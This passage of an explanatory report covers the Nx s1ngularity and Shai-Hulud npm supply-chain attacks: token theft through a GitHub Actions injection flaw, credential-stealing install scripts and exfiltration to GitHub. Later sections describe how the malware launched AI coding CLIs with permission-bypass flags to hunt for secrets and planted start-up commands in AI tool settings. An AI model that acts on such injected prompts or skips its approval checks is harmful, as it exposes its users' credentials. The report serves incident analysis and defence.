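# The Nx s1ngularity and Shai-Hulud npm attacks: stolen publishing tokens, AI coding tools and data theft through GitHub

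## What are these attacks, and what must one know to follow them?

s1ngularity and Shai-Hulud are the names of two attacks on software developers in August and September 2025. Both went through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages (ready-made pieces of code on which other programs build). The command-line program that installs these packages is also called npm. In each attack someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious packages, and those packages then stole credentials from the developers who installed them.

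The first attack struck Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers released malicious versions of several Nx packages using a stolen publish token, a credential that lets its holder release new versions of certain npm packages. They had obtained the token through a flaw in one of the project's automated jobs. The packages stayed on npm for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account. On each machine, the malware searched for secrets, which are passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system, and tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini if the developer had them. It then uploaded the results to a public repository that it created in the victim's own account on GitHub, the code-hosting site that owns npm. Moving stolen data out of a victim's machine or network is called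 exfiltration. The repositories had names like "s1ngularity-repository", which gave the attack its name. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025), researchers confirmed that more than 2,000 distinct secrets leaked in this first phase.

Shai-Hulud, named after the giant sandworms in the *Dune* novels, followed about three weeks later. It was a worm, a program that spreads copies of itself. When it found a publish token, it put its code into the victim's other packages and published those too. It compromised over 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust, and Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute called the worm "a supply chain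 attack that conducts a supply chain attack" (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2025). Datadog Security Labs reports that researchers believe the same group carried out both attacks and started the worm with tokens that victims of the Nx attack had failed to replace, but its review offers no direct evidence for either point.

### What happens when a developer installs a package

Every npm package contains a file, package.json, that lists the other packages it needs, called its dependencies. Those packages have dependencies of their own, so one install command can bring in hundreds of packages the developer has never heard of. CISA therefore told organisations to look for compromised packages among these indirect dependencies as well as among the packages they had chosen themselves.

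The list usually gives a range of acceptable versions for each dependency. Version numbers have three parts, and a common kind of range accepts every later release with the same first part. A project that asks for Nx 21.0.0 or later, but below 22.0.0, will accept 21.5.0, one of the malicious releases, once it is published. If the developer names a package without a version, npm installs the version labelled "latest". That label moves to each new release unless the publisher chooses otherwise. So in practice, whoever can publish a package decides what the next person to install it receives.

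A lock file limits this by recording the exact versions from an earlier installation, which npm keeps using until someone updates or adds dependencies. CISA's advice to "pin" dependencies to releases from before 16 September 2025 is a similar precaution, because pinning fixes each dependency at a known version and stops npm from installing a newer one.

A malicious package can run code during installation, before anyone uses it. Any package can include an install script, a command that runs automatically either before the package's files are set up (preinstall) or after (postinstall). These scripts have legitimate uses, mainly compiling parts of a package for the machine it is being installed on. They run with the developer's permissions, so they can open any file the developer can open and connect to the internet as freely as the developer's browser.

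The developer may also see nothing unusual. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed a 2026 relative of the worm and found that its preinstall script started a background process and let the installation finish with no error or warning. In another 2026 case, victims only had to install the package, not import it or run anything with it, according to *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

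All this was npm's standard behaviour in 2025. Since version 12, npm runs the install scripts of dependencies only if the project explicitly allows them, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explained beforehand. The same rule applies to packages that declare no script but include a build file, binding.gyp, which causes npm to start a compilation. According to the blogger Robert, version 12 came out on 8 July 2026 and still runs a project's own scripts. Older versions of npm keep the old behaviour.

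### Where the secrets are, and what a token allows

A working developer's machine holds a good many secrets, most of them in predictable places. Five matter here:

- **Environment variables** are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it. Developers often pass keys to their tools this way, and an install script inherits them along with everything else.
- **.npmrc** is npm's settings file. On the machine of someone who publishes packages it often contains a publish token, in plain text.
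- **.env files** sit in project folders and hold that project's settings, such as database passwords and keys for paid services.
- **SSH keys** are files, normally in one folder of the home directory, that let their owner log in to servers or send code to GitHub without typing a password. A passphrase can protect them, though many have none.
- **The GitHub command-line program** keeps the user logged in by storing a GitHub token. Any program running under the same user account can ask it to print that token.

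Malware can go through such a list in moments. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* analyzes worm code from May 2026 whose first phase reads more than 1,000 known locations, copies the environment variables and requests the token from the GitHub program. The worm doesn't have to break in, in the usual sense, because it runs under the developer's account, which has permission to read all of this.

Both attacks involve two kinds of token. One is the publish token, which lets an attacker release new versions of packages but not change the source code on GitHub. Depending on its scope, a stolen publish token puts at risk either every package its owner can publish or only those the owner named when creating it. Some publish tokens also work without two-factor authentication, the extra check (a code or a hardware key) that npm can require of a person. Automated jobs need these tokens because no person is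 present to complete the check, but they are also the most useful kind to a thief.

A GitHub token lets a program act on GitHub as a user or as an automated job. Depending on the token's permissions, its holder can read private repositories, change code, create repositories or make private ones public. In the Nx attack, the attackers first used such tokens to create the repositories that received the stolen data. Datadog Security Labs reports that they later used the tokens to expose thousands of private repositories. Someone who controls a repository can also get a publish token if the project keeps one there for its automated releases.

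A stolen token works until it expires or someone cancels it. Cancelling a token or other secret and issuing a new one is called rotation. Rotation is tedious when an organisation uses hundreds of secrets and has no complete list of them, and stolen tokens can remain valid for weeks after the theft becomes widely known.

Another defence is a network allowlist, which limits where data can be sent by letting a machine connect only to named destinations. GitHub and npm are hard to leave off the list because developers need both for their work, and the Nx malware sent the data it stole to GitHub. The first Shai-Hulud worm also used GitHub, along with an address at webhook.site, a separate service that CISA advised organisations to block.

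### Workflows, trusted publishing and provenance

A workflow is an automated job that GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs for a repository in response to an event. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* lists testing code, building software and deploying applications as typical uses. Many projects also publish their npm packages this way. Each run takes place on a machine called a runner, with a temporary GitHub token and whichever of the repository's stored secrets the job needs. An attacker who gets code into a workflow may therefore get the token and those secrets.

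Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored publish token. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes how it works. The maintainer registers a particular workflow, in a particular repository, with npm as the package's publisher. During a run, the workflow gets a signed proof of identity from GitHub, and npm accepts this in return for a credential that expires within minutes. The feature became generally available in July 2025, a month before the Nx attack, and the Nx team adopted it after the attack.

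Provenance is a signed record of which repository and workflow built a package version. The malicious Nx releases had none, which is how the Nx team knew they had not come from its own release process. npm installed them anyway because it does not require provenance. Valid provenance does not prove that a package is safe, either. Unit 42 points out that if attackers get their code into the genuine workflow, the resulting package will have genuine provenance.

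### AI coding programs and their permissions

An AI coding CLI (command-line interface) is a terminal program that uses a language model to read files and run commands for a developer. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. The developer types a request in ordinary language, such as "find out why this test fails". The program sends the request to the model, which responds with an action, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a command. The program carries out the action on the developer's machine and returns the result to the model, which responds with the next action, until the task is done.

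These commands, like install scripts, run under the developer's account. In its ordinary mode, the program stops before an action that could do damage, typically changing a file or running a command, shows the user the planned action, and waits for approval. The user can refuse, agree once, or agree to all actions of that kind for the rest of the session. Reading files inside the project usually needs no approval.

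A permission-bypass flag is a start-up option that switches these questions off. In Claude Code it is called "--dangerously-skip-permissions". Developers use such flags for long tasks that they do not want to supervise, preferably on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. The flag gives the program no rights on the computer that the developer's account lacked before, but it removes the user's chance to refuse an action. Any program running under the developer's account, including an install script, can also start the AI tool with the flag and supply the request.

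AI coding tools also read settings from the project folder, and some of those settings can start commands. Claude Code, for example, can run a command whenever a session begins. Several worms in 2026, including the one Akamai analysed, planted such a command so that they would start again later. In Unit 42's sample, the command planted for Claude Code failed because it looked for a file that the worm had never put there. Only a similar command in the settings of VS Code, a code editor, reached the malicious code.

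### Chronology

"Shai-Hulud" now refers to a family of worms, and it is not always clear which worms belong to it. A group that calls itself TeamPCP has claimed "Mini Shai-Hulud", the version of spring 2026. But the worm's code became public on 12 May 2026, Akamai reports, and since then similar code has been weak evidence of who is behind an attack. Even before that, Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports, researchers at the security company Socket could not tell whether a February 2026 worm was a direct descendant or a copycat. An earlier "3.0" appeared in a single package and looked like a test by the attackers, according to Techzine's *On the heels of 2.0, Shai Hulud 3.0 emerges*. The table leaves out two June 2026 worms with similar methods, which are described in SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via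 GitHub Repos* and JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026). JFrog calls IronWorm a "cousin" of Shai-Hulud.

The counts are also not always comparable. For ChainDrop, the largest wave of summer 2026, Unit 42 reports over 400 packages, while TechRadar reports over 1,300 (*New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*). *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) treats the lower figure as the count from the first four hours and the higher one as a later tally. For one of the May waves, ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* counts malicious versions rather than packages, and a single package can have many versions.

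The latest attack clearly labelled Shai-Hulud compromised a package from Tensorlake, a company that provides isolated environments for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) assigns the attack to the ChainDrop line. A worm called testmetest appeared later that month. TecnoAndroid's *Worm npm testmetest* places it in the same series of attacks on npm and GitHub but does not trace its code to Shai-Hulud.

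| Date | Event | Extent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Nx attack (s1ngularity) | Malicious Nx packages on npm for four hours | Strumpflohner |
| Mid-September 2025 | Shai-Hulud, the first worm | Over 500 packages | CISA |
| November 2025 | Shai-Hulud 2.0 | Return of the worm, with code to wipe data | Akamai |
| February 2026 | SANDWORM_MODE, descendant or copycat | 19 packages with names imitating popular tools | Help Net Security |
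| April–May 2026 | Mini Shai-Hulud | More than 170 npm packages by mid-May | Trent |
| May 2026 | Wave through the @antv packages | 639 malicious versions in one hour | ITPro |
| 4 August 2026 | ChainDrop | Over 400 packages, later over 1,300 | Trent |
| September 2026 | Return of the @antv worm, unchanged | Four packages | ITPro |
| 8 October 2026 | Tensorlake | One package, caught about 11 minutes after release | Mishcon de Reya |
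| 19–25 October 2026 | testmetest, kinship unproven | At least 18 packages; 42 legitimate GitHub repositories infected, some since July | TecnoAndroid |

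## How did the attackers get Nx's publishing token?

The Nx team kept its publish token on GitHub, as a secret for the workflow that released new versions. Outsiders can't normally read such a secret. The attackers reached it through a different workflow, which had no secrets but ran with a GitHub token that could write to the Nx repository. The team's security advisory gives the fullest account, and OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces it in full. The team recorded all times in US Eastern Daylight Time (EDT), four hours behind UTC.

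### A title check that ran commands

Most contributors to an open-source project can't change its repository directly. They work in a copy under their own account (a fork), then open a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge their changes into the original. Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request on a public repository and write almost anything in its title.

At 4:31 PM EDT on 21 August 2025, the Nx team merged a workflow to check automatically that pull request titles followed its formatting rules. One step pasted the title into a short script for the shell, the program that runs typed commands, so that the job would print it. Nesbitt, a blogger on open-source packaging, explains that GitHub pastes in the title before the shell reads the script. The shell therefore receives a single piece of text, with no marker separating the Nx team's code from a stranger's title. If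 the title contained the shell's notation for running a command, the shell ran that command. The usual remedy, given in *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack* (Houwing, 2025), is to pass the title as an environment variable so that the shell handles it as data.

The flaw would have mattered much less if the Nx team had triggered the workflow with pull_request instead of pull_request_target. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains the difference. With pull_request, GitHub runs the workflow file as it stands in the pull request. A stranger may have edited that file, so for pull requests from forks the job gets a read-only token and no other secrets. With pull_request_target, GitHub runs the workflow file from the repository that receives the pull request, and gives the job that repository's own token and access to its secrets. Maintainers use it for tasks such as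 labeling outsiders' pull requests. This is safe as long as the job doesn't execute anything the outsider supplied, but the Nx workflow executed the pull request's title.

The job's token could also write to the repository. Until February 2023, GitHub gave workflow tokens read and write access by default. It then switched to read-only, but only for new repositories, and Nx's older one kept the original setting, according to Strumpflohner. The newer default might not have been enough, because according to GitHub documentation quoted by Houwing, pull_request_target grants write access unless the workflow file lists narrower permissions.

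An AI coding tool probably wrote the workflow. Houwing found the label "Generated with Claude Code" on it, and Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) also estimates that Claude Code generated it. Neither the label nor Snyk's report establishes how much a person changed the workflow afterwards. The team's rules required a human reviewer to approve every pull request, so at least one person presumably read the workflow and approved it. People were also making this mistake without AI. Nesbitt points out that workflows like this one resemble the examples in GitHub's documentation and in thousands of other repositories.

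### The fix that left copies behind

At 10:48 PM on the day of the merge, security researcher Adnan Khan posted a warning about the flaw on X. The Nx team noticed the post at 3:17 PM the next day. After what it later called a "cursory review", it removed the workflow from the main branch at 3:45 PM. (A branch is a parallel version of the code within one repository.) The team understood by then that an attacker could run commands through a title. But the title check had no access to secrets, so the team did not see how the flaw could expose one and regarded the removal as a precaution.

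The flawed workflow file was removed from the main branch after about 23 hours, but any other branch that contained it kept its copy. In 2025, GitHub ran pull_request_target workflows from the pull request's target branch, which is chosen by whoever opens the pull request. An attacker could therefore still run the flawed workflow by opening a pull request against a branch that had it.

veganmosfet (2025), in *The nx Supply Chain Attack*, tested this in a small repository with two branches. After removing a similar workflow from the main branch only, the blogger opened a pull request against the other branch, and the command in the title still ran. veganmosfet was not certain that the attackers had done exactly the same, but the Nx team also reproduced the attack through an outdated branch.

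Gooding (2025), in *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft*, argues that the post on X gave the attackers a head start because it explained how the flaw could lead to the npm token. The attackers struck less than three days later, but nobody has shown that they read the post, and the workflow was public. If Gooding describes the post correctly, it also contained the step that the Nx team missed. The team had an address for private reports, but the repository had no instructions to use it until the team added them after the attack.

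### From the title to the publish token

The attackers used the flaw on the afternoon of 24 August. Their pull request no longer exists, so the team pieced the events together from GitHub's audit logs, with help from outsiders. In Strumpflohner's account the attack went like this:

1. The attackers opened a pull request with commands in its title, and the title check ran them.
2. The commands extracted the job's GitHub token.
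3. With this token the attackers created a new branch in the Nx repository, on which their own script replaced one that the publish workflow normally used.
4. They started the publish workflow on that branch through GitHub's API, the interface through which programs send GitHub instructions.
5. The workflow ran the script with the publish token available to it, and the script sent the token to the attackers.
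6. They deleted branches and the records of workflow runs to cover their tracks.

The title check never had access to the publish token. Nesbitt writes that it did, but the advisory contradicts this. The attackers had to get the token through the publish workflow, which explains why the team had underestimated the flaw.

The attackers could start the publish workflow from outside because it had a manual trigger, which the maintainers used to release test versions of pull requests. A program can also use the trigger, on any branch, if it has a token with write access to the repository.

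The attackers replaced a script rather than the workflow file because, as veganmosfet explains, the job's token could change ordinary code but not workflow files. This limit gave little protection because the publish workflow loaded a script from the repository, which GitHub treated as ordinary code. Houwing notes that the workflow also gave the publish token to the whole job, although only the publishing step needed it. Any script that ran in the job could therefore read the token.

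How the attackers extracted the GitHub token is less clear. In a test, veganmosfet read the token from the settings where GitHub's standard download step had stored it. Houwing speculates that the attackers searched the runner's memory instead. Either way, they had little time, because such a token stops working when its job ends.

The attackers seem to have prepared the script in advance. The OSV advisory dates the commit (the recorded change) with the malicious script to 4:50 PM, the pull request to 5:04 PM and the deletion of the publish workflow's run to 5:11 PM. So the script existed 14 minutes before the attackers had any rights in the Nx repository. The team also says the commit came from a fork, which is probably where the attackers wrote it. Everything that required the stolen GitHub token took seven minutes at most. Houwing says that actions taken with such a token appear under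 GitHub's own automation account, so they hardly stand out.

### Why the existing safeguards did not help

Nx had frequent security audits, and designated owners had to approve every code change. Several of its technical safeguards worked as designed, but they didn't cover the route the attackers used.

The attackers could get the publish token without writing to the main branch or other important branches, where branch protection blocked direct writes. The token was a repository secret, which GitHub makes available to workflows on every branch, including new ones. Houwing recommends environment secrets for anything critical. GitHub releases these only to branches the project has named and, if the project chooses, only after a person approves. GitHub (2026) has acknowledged in a security roadmap that secrets scoped to a repository or organisation are difficult to use safely.

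Two more rules were supposed to keep outsiders away from the token. GitHub withheld it from workflows running in forks, and the publish workflow ran its main jobs only in repositories belonging to nrwl, the Nx company's GitHub account. Both rules depend on where a workflow runs, so the attackers satisfied them once they could create a branch in the real Nx repository.

On npm, every maintainer needed two-factor authentication to log in but not to publish, so the attackers could publish with the stolen token alone. Their releases lacked provenance, which later showed that they were fake but did not prevent their publication.

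At 3:52 PM on 22 August, seven minutes after removing the workflow from the main branch, the team also enabled CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws in code. CodeQL reported nothing critical, but the flawed file was already gone from the main branch, and the result did not apply to copies elsewhere. Houwing believes CodeQL would have caught the injection flaw if the team had enabled its workflow checks earlier.

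Strumpflohner notes that pull_request_target bypasses the normal restrictions on outsiders' workflows, so GitHub might never have asked anyone to approve the attackers' run, even if Nx had required approval for every outsider's run. This casts doubt on Houwing's suggestion that such a requirement might also have led a maintainer to spot the odd title.

The Nx team later said its single critical mistake was letting anyone who gained access to its repository publish to npm. That seems a better diagnosis than the injection flaw alone, because reviewers will sometimes miss a bad line, and at Nx one bad line in a minor workflow was enough to expose the publishing token.

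### Nineteen malicious versions

The attackers held the token for two days before using it. Between 6:32 PM and 8:37 PM on 26 August, they published 19 malicious versions, eight of the main nx package and 11 across seven supporting packages.

| Time (EDT) | Version | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| 6:32 PM | 21.5.0 | nx, @nx/devkit, @nx/js, @nx/workspace, @nx/node, @nx/eslint |
| 6:32 PM | 3.2.0 | @nx/key, @nx/enterprise-cloud |
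| 6:39 PM | 20.9.0 | nx, @nx/devkit, @nx/js, @nx/workspace, @nx/node |
| 7:54 PM | 20.10.0 and 21.6.0 | nx |
| 8:16 PM | 20.11.0 | nx |
| 8:17 PM | 21.7.0 | nx |
| 8:37 PM | 20.12.0 and 21.8.0 | nx |

The times come from the advisory's timeline. The advisory's list of affected versions differs from it on one point, giving 8:42 PM for version 20.9.0 of the four supporting packages.

The attackers published in both the 20 and 21 series, so they also reached projects whose version ranges kept them on the 20 series.

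A user warned the maintainers in a public GitHub issue at 8:30 PM, and another did so three minutes later. At 8:37 PM the attackers published two more versions. Nobody on the team saw the reports until 9:58 PM, and by then a GitHub user had also contacted npm's support staff. The team member who noticed the issue alerted colleagues on Slack, and they tried to reach the owner of the token and the owner of the nrwl organisation. npm removed most of the malicious versions at 10:44 PM and cancelled the publish tokens of everyone who could release Nx packages.

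The team's figure of four hours is the time from the first release to this removal. Snyk gives about 5 hours 20 minutes, which matches the time until the organisation's owner revoked access to the compromised account. npm did not remove the malicious versions of @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud until 6:20 AM on 27 August, nearly twelve hours after their release, so neither figure applies to those packages.

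The team published its advisory at 1:53 AM and began notifying users and clients about 40 minutes later. At 3:33 AM it learned that Nx Console, its extension for the VS Code editor, had been automatically installing the newest version of the nx package. It released a corrected extension at 8:33 AM and had moved all its packages to trusted publishing by 11:57 AM.

At that point the team still didn't know how the attackers had obtained the token. It received a tip about the malicious commit at 1:23 PM, connected it to the workflow runs of 24 August half an hour later, and reproduced the attack at 2:50 PM. At 3:14 PM it finished removing the flawed workflow from every branch, almost six days after merging it. Strumpflohner reports that the team had meanwhile disabled all publishing workflows and outside contributors' access.

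### What GitHub changed afterwards

Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always taken pull_request_target workflows from a repository's default branch, normally the main one, so attackers can no longer use vulnerable versions left on outdated branches. GitHub made the change because attackers had exploited old workflows that maintainers believed they had fixed, according to its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). The报告 doesn't mention Nx, but under the new rule the removal of the vulnerable workflow on 22 August would have worked. Nx would still have been vulnerable for the 23 hours before the removal.

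In 2026, GitHub added rules that let a project decide who may start its workflows and through which events (GitHub, 2026). These should hinder attacks including the abuse of manual triggers. GitHub also plans to block pull_request_target by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026, a month later than it first intended (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, GitHub, 2026). Projects that depend on the trigger can explicitly allow it.

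Blocking this one trigger would leave similar routes open. Nesbitt describes an attack in April 2026 on elementary-data, a Python package. Someone using a two-day-old GitHub account commented on an old pull request. A workflow that responded to comments pasted the text into a shell script, and its token could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to start the project's release workflow, and a malicious version was public within ten minutes. The method resembled the one used against Nx, but the new default does not block the comment event that triggered this workflow.

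## What did the malicious Nx packages do on a developer's machine?

When a developer installed one of the 19 malicious versions, npm ran its postinstall script, telemetry.js. The script stole credentials, though its name suggests that it reports usage statistics.

Kurmi (2025), a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, printed one version of the script in full in *s1ngularity: Popular Nx Build System Package Compromised with Data-Stealing Malware*, so readers can follow its steps in order. The attackers used at least three versions that evening, according to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a later study by the security company Wiz. Researchers describe differences in the instructions for AI tools, the time limits on those tools, and the name of the repository.

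### From installation to upload

The script first copied the environment variables into memory, along with the machine's name and operating system. On Windows, it then stopped without saving or sending anything. Nobody has explained why the attackers excluded Windows. One function in the script contains a branch for Windows, so they may have planned to support it or reused code that did.

On macOS and Linux, the script looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started each one it found and told it to write a list of promising files to a temporary file. In Kurmi's version, the script waited up to 200 seconds for each tool, so an installation could hang for ten minutes on a machine with all three.

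Ordinary code collected the tokens. The script retrieved the token stored by the GitHub command-line program and kept it if it began like one of two common types. Hsu (2026) points out in *Postmortem*, the Nx team's account of a later attack, that malware could also have read this token from a file or searched the program's memory for it. For npm, the script checked whether a user was logged in. If so, it copied the whole .npmrc file from the home directory, including any publish token in it.

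Analysts usually list SSH keys, .env files and cryptocurrency wallets among the things the malware stole. The version Kurmi analyzed relied on AI tools to find these files because it had no code of its own to do so. It copied every readable file on the list the tools wrote, and without a list it copied none of these files. It stole environment variables and tokens without using AI.

The script needed the GitHub token to upload the data. It used the token to create a public repository called s1ngularity-repository in the victim's account, waited a second and a half, and uploaded a single file, results.b64. The file held everything the script had collected, including the GitHub token. Later versions of the malware added "-0" or "-1" to the repository's name.

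The script encoded the file three times in base64, a way of writing any data in letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can reverse base64 in seconds because it needs no key, but it hides the recognizable beginnings of tokens from simple scanning tools. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches GitHub for leaked secrets, suspects that this was its purpose. Some reports describe only double encoding, possibly because GitHub's upload interface takes files in base64 and removes one layer when it stores them.

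### The shutdown line

Just before it read the listed files, the script added a line to .bashrc and .zshrc, the start-up files whose commands the shell runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The line was a command to shut down the computer immediately, using administrator rights.

Opening a new terminal window therefore switched the machine off automatically only for people who could use administrator rights without a password. The OSV advisory explains that for everyone else, the terminal asked for the system password and the machine shut down if the user typed it. Several reports omit this distinction and say that every new terminal window switched the machine off.

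It's unclear what the attackers gained from this line. Kurmi describes it as a means of persistence as well as sabotage, but it did not restart the malware or give the attackers any further access. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* suggests that the attackers wanted to keep victims out of their machines while they exploited the data. If so, the method was poor, because victims can cancel tokens from another device and an unexpected shutdown gives them a good reason to investigate. McCarty (2025), in *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, says the line may have been meant to hinder investigators, but calls it "unnecessarily noisy".

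Changes to .zshrc or other local files probably helped some people find the infection. McCarty spoke to several victims who had noticed such changes, but none had taken the most important step of disabling their GitHub or npm keys. The line in .zshrc may also have led to the first public warning, two hours after the first malicious release, but Kurmi says only that a user reported suspicious behaviour.

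### How opening an editor was enough

Some victims told the Nx team that they had no projects that used Nx, but they did have Nx Console, the team's VS Code extension. When the extension started, it used npx to check the version number of the newest Nx release. npx is a companion program to npm that downloads a package and runs it straight away. It had to install the Nx package to get the version number, and the installation ran the postinstall script.

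Anyone who opened VS Code with an affected version of the extension between 6:37 PM and 10:44 PM EDT on 26 August could therefore have run the malware without typing a command. A project's lock file did not prevent this, because the extension always requested the latest version of Nx. Kurmi traces the problem to one change in the extension that introduced the check and a second that made npx install the package without asking the user.

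The OSV advisory lists the affected versions as 18.6.30 to 18.65.1, while a GitHub comment that Kurmi quotes lists 18.63.x to 18.65.x. The advisory's 18.6.30 looks like a typo for 18.63.0. The extension for JetBrains editors did not make this check.

Nobody has published a count of the people infected this way. Nx Console had more than 2.2 million installations in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), but only people who started the editor with an affected version during those four hours were at risk. Wiz's earlier report, *s1ngularity: supply chain attack leaks secrets on GitHub*, says the malware often reached developers' machines through the extension. It also ran in some build pipelines, including GitHub Actions.

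The advisory warns that AI agents, other editor extensions, scripts and indirect dependencies can install packages just as quietly. For example, it says an AI coding CLI may install a missing package while trying to fix a failing test, but it does not report a case of this happening.

Version 18.66.0 of Nx Console no longer installed Nx to check its version. Strumpflohner writes that the team also added provenance checks to Nx and Nx Console for when they run the newest Nx. These checks address the 2025 attack route, in which a genuine extension fetched a malicious package.

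On 18 May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console itself, in the name of an Nx contributor whose GitHub token other malware had stolen a week earlier. Hsu reports that the version stayed on Microsoft's marketplace for about 11 minutes and on Open VSX, an alternative marketplace, for about 36, although The Hacker News had reported that the Open VSX edition was unaffected. Microsoft counted 28 installations, but the Nx team's own data recorded about 6,000 activations, and the two had not reconciled their figures when Hsu wrote.

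### How many people lost secrets

The repositories were the most visible trace of the attack, and the main estimates of its size are based on them. Early reports gave a loose figure of "thousands" of repositories. More careful counts are lower, and they measure different things. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) gives one such count, based on public data on GitHub activity.

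| Source | Basis of the count | Victims or repositories | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gooding and colleagues | Public data on GitHub activity | More than 1,000 accounts | No count |
| GitGuardian | Its own monitoring of GitHub, which keeps track of deleted repositories | 1,346 repositories, 1,079 of them with at least one secret | 2,349 distinct secrets, about half still valid |
| Wiz | Users with public leaks; data collected for more than 1,000 cases | More than 1,700 users | More than 2,000 distinct, verified secrets |

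Wiz counted more users than GitGuardian counted repositories, even though one victim could have several repositories if different versions of the malware ran on the same machine. Timing explains part of the gap, because GitGuardian's figures come from 27 August, when new repositories were still appearing, and Wiz published its study after the end of the month. The two companies may also have seen different parts of GitHub, but neither has compared its list with the other's.

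GitGuardian found no secret in 267 of the repositories it identified. Any repository the malware created should have contained at least one, because the malware needed a GitHub token to create it and included that token in the file it uploaded. Some uploads may have failed after the repository was created. GitGuardian also searched by name, and anyone can give a repository that name, so some may not have come from the malware. In the encoded data, GitGuardian found a link to the music video for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". It attributes the joke to an attacker, though a bystander could have made it just as easily.

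For similar reasons, the 1,079 repositories may not represent 1,079 machines, although GitGuardian calls them "compromised developer systems" in its summary. Two repositories may come from one laptop, and some of the machines were probably runners in build pipelines.

The totals for secrets are closer, but "verified" and "valid" may not mean the same thing. GitGuardian found that over 1,100 of its 2,349 secrets still worked when it checked them. Wiz does not say how it verified its 2,000. GitHub credentials dominate both sets, with smaller numbers for npm, cloud services such as AWS, and AI services such as OpenAI. The most common kind in GitGuardian's data was a GitHub OAuth key, a token that GitHub issues to an application the user has approved. GitGuardian connects this with Nx's own GitHub application. A simpler explanation is that the GitHub command-line program normally uses this kind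 of token, and the malware needed that program's token for every upload.

None of these counts include machines where the malware ran but found no usable GitHub login. On those machines, the script still collected the environment variables, copied any npm credentials, started the AI tools and added the shutdown line. But it had no token to create a repository with, and Kurmi's version had no other way to send the data out. Wiz says an unknown number of other Nx users may be in this group, with their secrets collected and saved to disk. In Kurmi's version, however, the data the script itself collected stayed in memory and disappeared when the script ended, though the list of files and the shutdown line could remain on disk.

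So a developer could have run the malware without ever having a suspicious repository. The advisory also recommends looking for the temporary list and checking GitHub's security log, which records the creation of a repository even if GitHub has since removed the repository. GitGuardian's finding that 85% of the infected systems ran macOS is limited too, because its data cover only systems that managed to upload something, and the malware excluded Windows.

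### Why hiding the repositories came too late

GitHub began making the repositories private at 5:05 AM EDT (09:05 UTC) on 27 August, which also removed them from its search results. Wiz estimated in its earlier report that the data had been public for around eight hours by then. The first victims' data was probably public for longer. The first malicious package appeared at 22:32:25 UTC the evening before, according to SafeDep's *nx Build System Compromised Targeting Linux and MacOS developers* (2025), and GitGuardian dates the first leak to 00:32:48 without giving a time zone. That is probably French summer time (UTC+2), because if it were UTC, a package with millions of weekly installations would have caused no leak for two hours. In that case, the first upload came 23 seconds after the release and stayed public for about ten and a half hours.

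New repositories also kept appearing. GitGuardian recorded the last leak it counted at 15:36:57 on 27 August, hours after GitHub acted, whichever time zone is used. At 4:50 PM Central European time, GitGuardian could still open ten of the repositories. npm had removed the malicious versions of the main package during the night, but copies remained on developers' machines and possibly in companies' internal registries. The advisory therefore told users to clear their caches and companies to purge the versions from those registries.

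During the night, anyone could find the repositories by searching GitHub for the name they shared. Wiz collected the data from more than a thousand of them for its research, and the attackers could have done the same. GitGuardian calls it a "safe bet" that the attackers downloaded everything before the repositories were hidden, and warns that opportunists may have taken copies too. Hiding a repository doesn't delete those copies or revoke the credentials in them, and within two days attackers were using stolen GitHub tokens to expose victims' private repositories.

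Removing the repositories made it harder for some victims to learn what they had lost. The Nx team had opened issues in the leaked repositories to warn their owners, but owners who could no longer open a repository had to ask GitHub's support staff for its contents. Employers often knew less, because the repositories were in developers' accounts, outside the logs that a company's security staff could see. Wiz contacted more than 50 seriously affected organisations, and the great majority said they had not heard about it before.

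According to Gooding and colleagues, victims could cancel the GitHub program's token only by withdrawing the program's authorisation in their account settings. They could then log in again to receive a new one. Wiz found that almost 80% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the evening of 29 August. Within about a day, GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk, leaving roughly 5% of the leaked tokens valid.

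## How did the malware use AI coding tools, and how much did it gain?

The Nx malware used AI coding tools only to find files worth stealing. Ordinary code in the install script did the rest, including opening those files and uploading their contents.

### How the search worked

The script looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and ran each one it found with a prompt and a flag that let the tool act without asking for approval. Snyk lists the flags as "--dangerously-skip-permissions" for Claude Code, "--yolo" for Gemini CLI and "--trust-all-tools" for Amazon Q.

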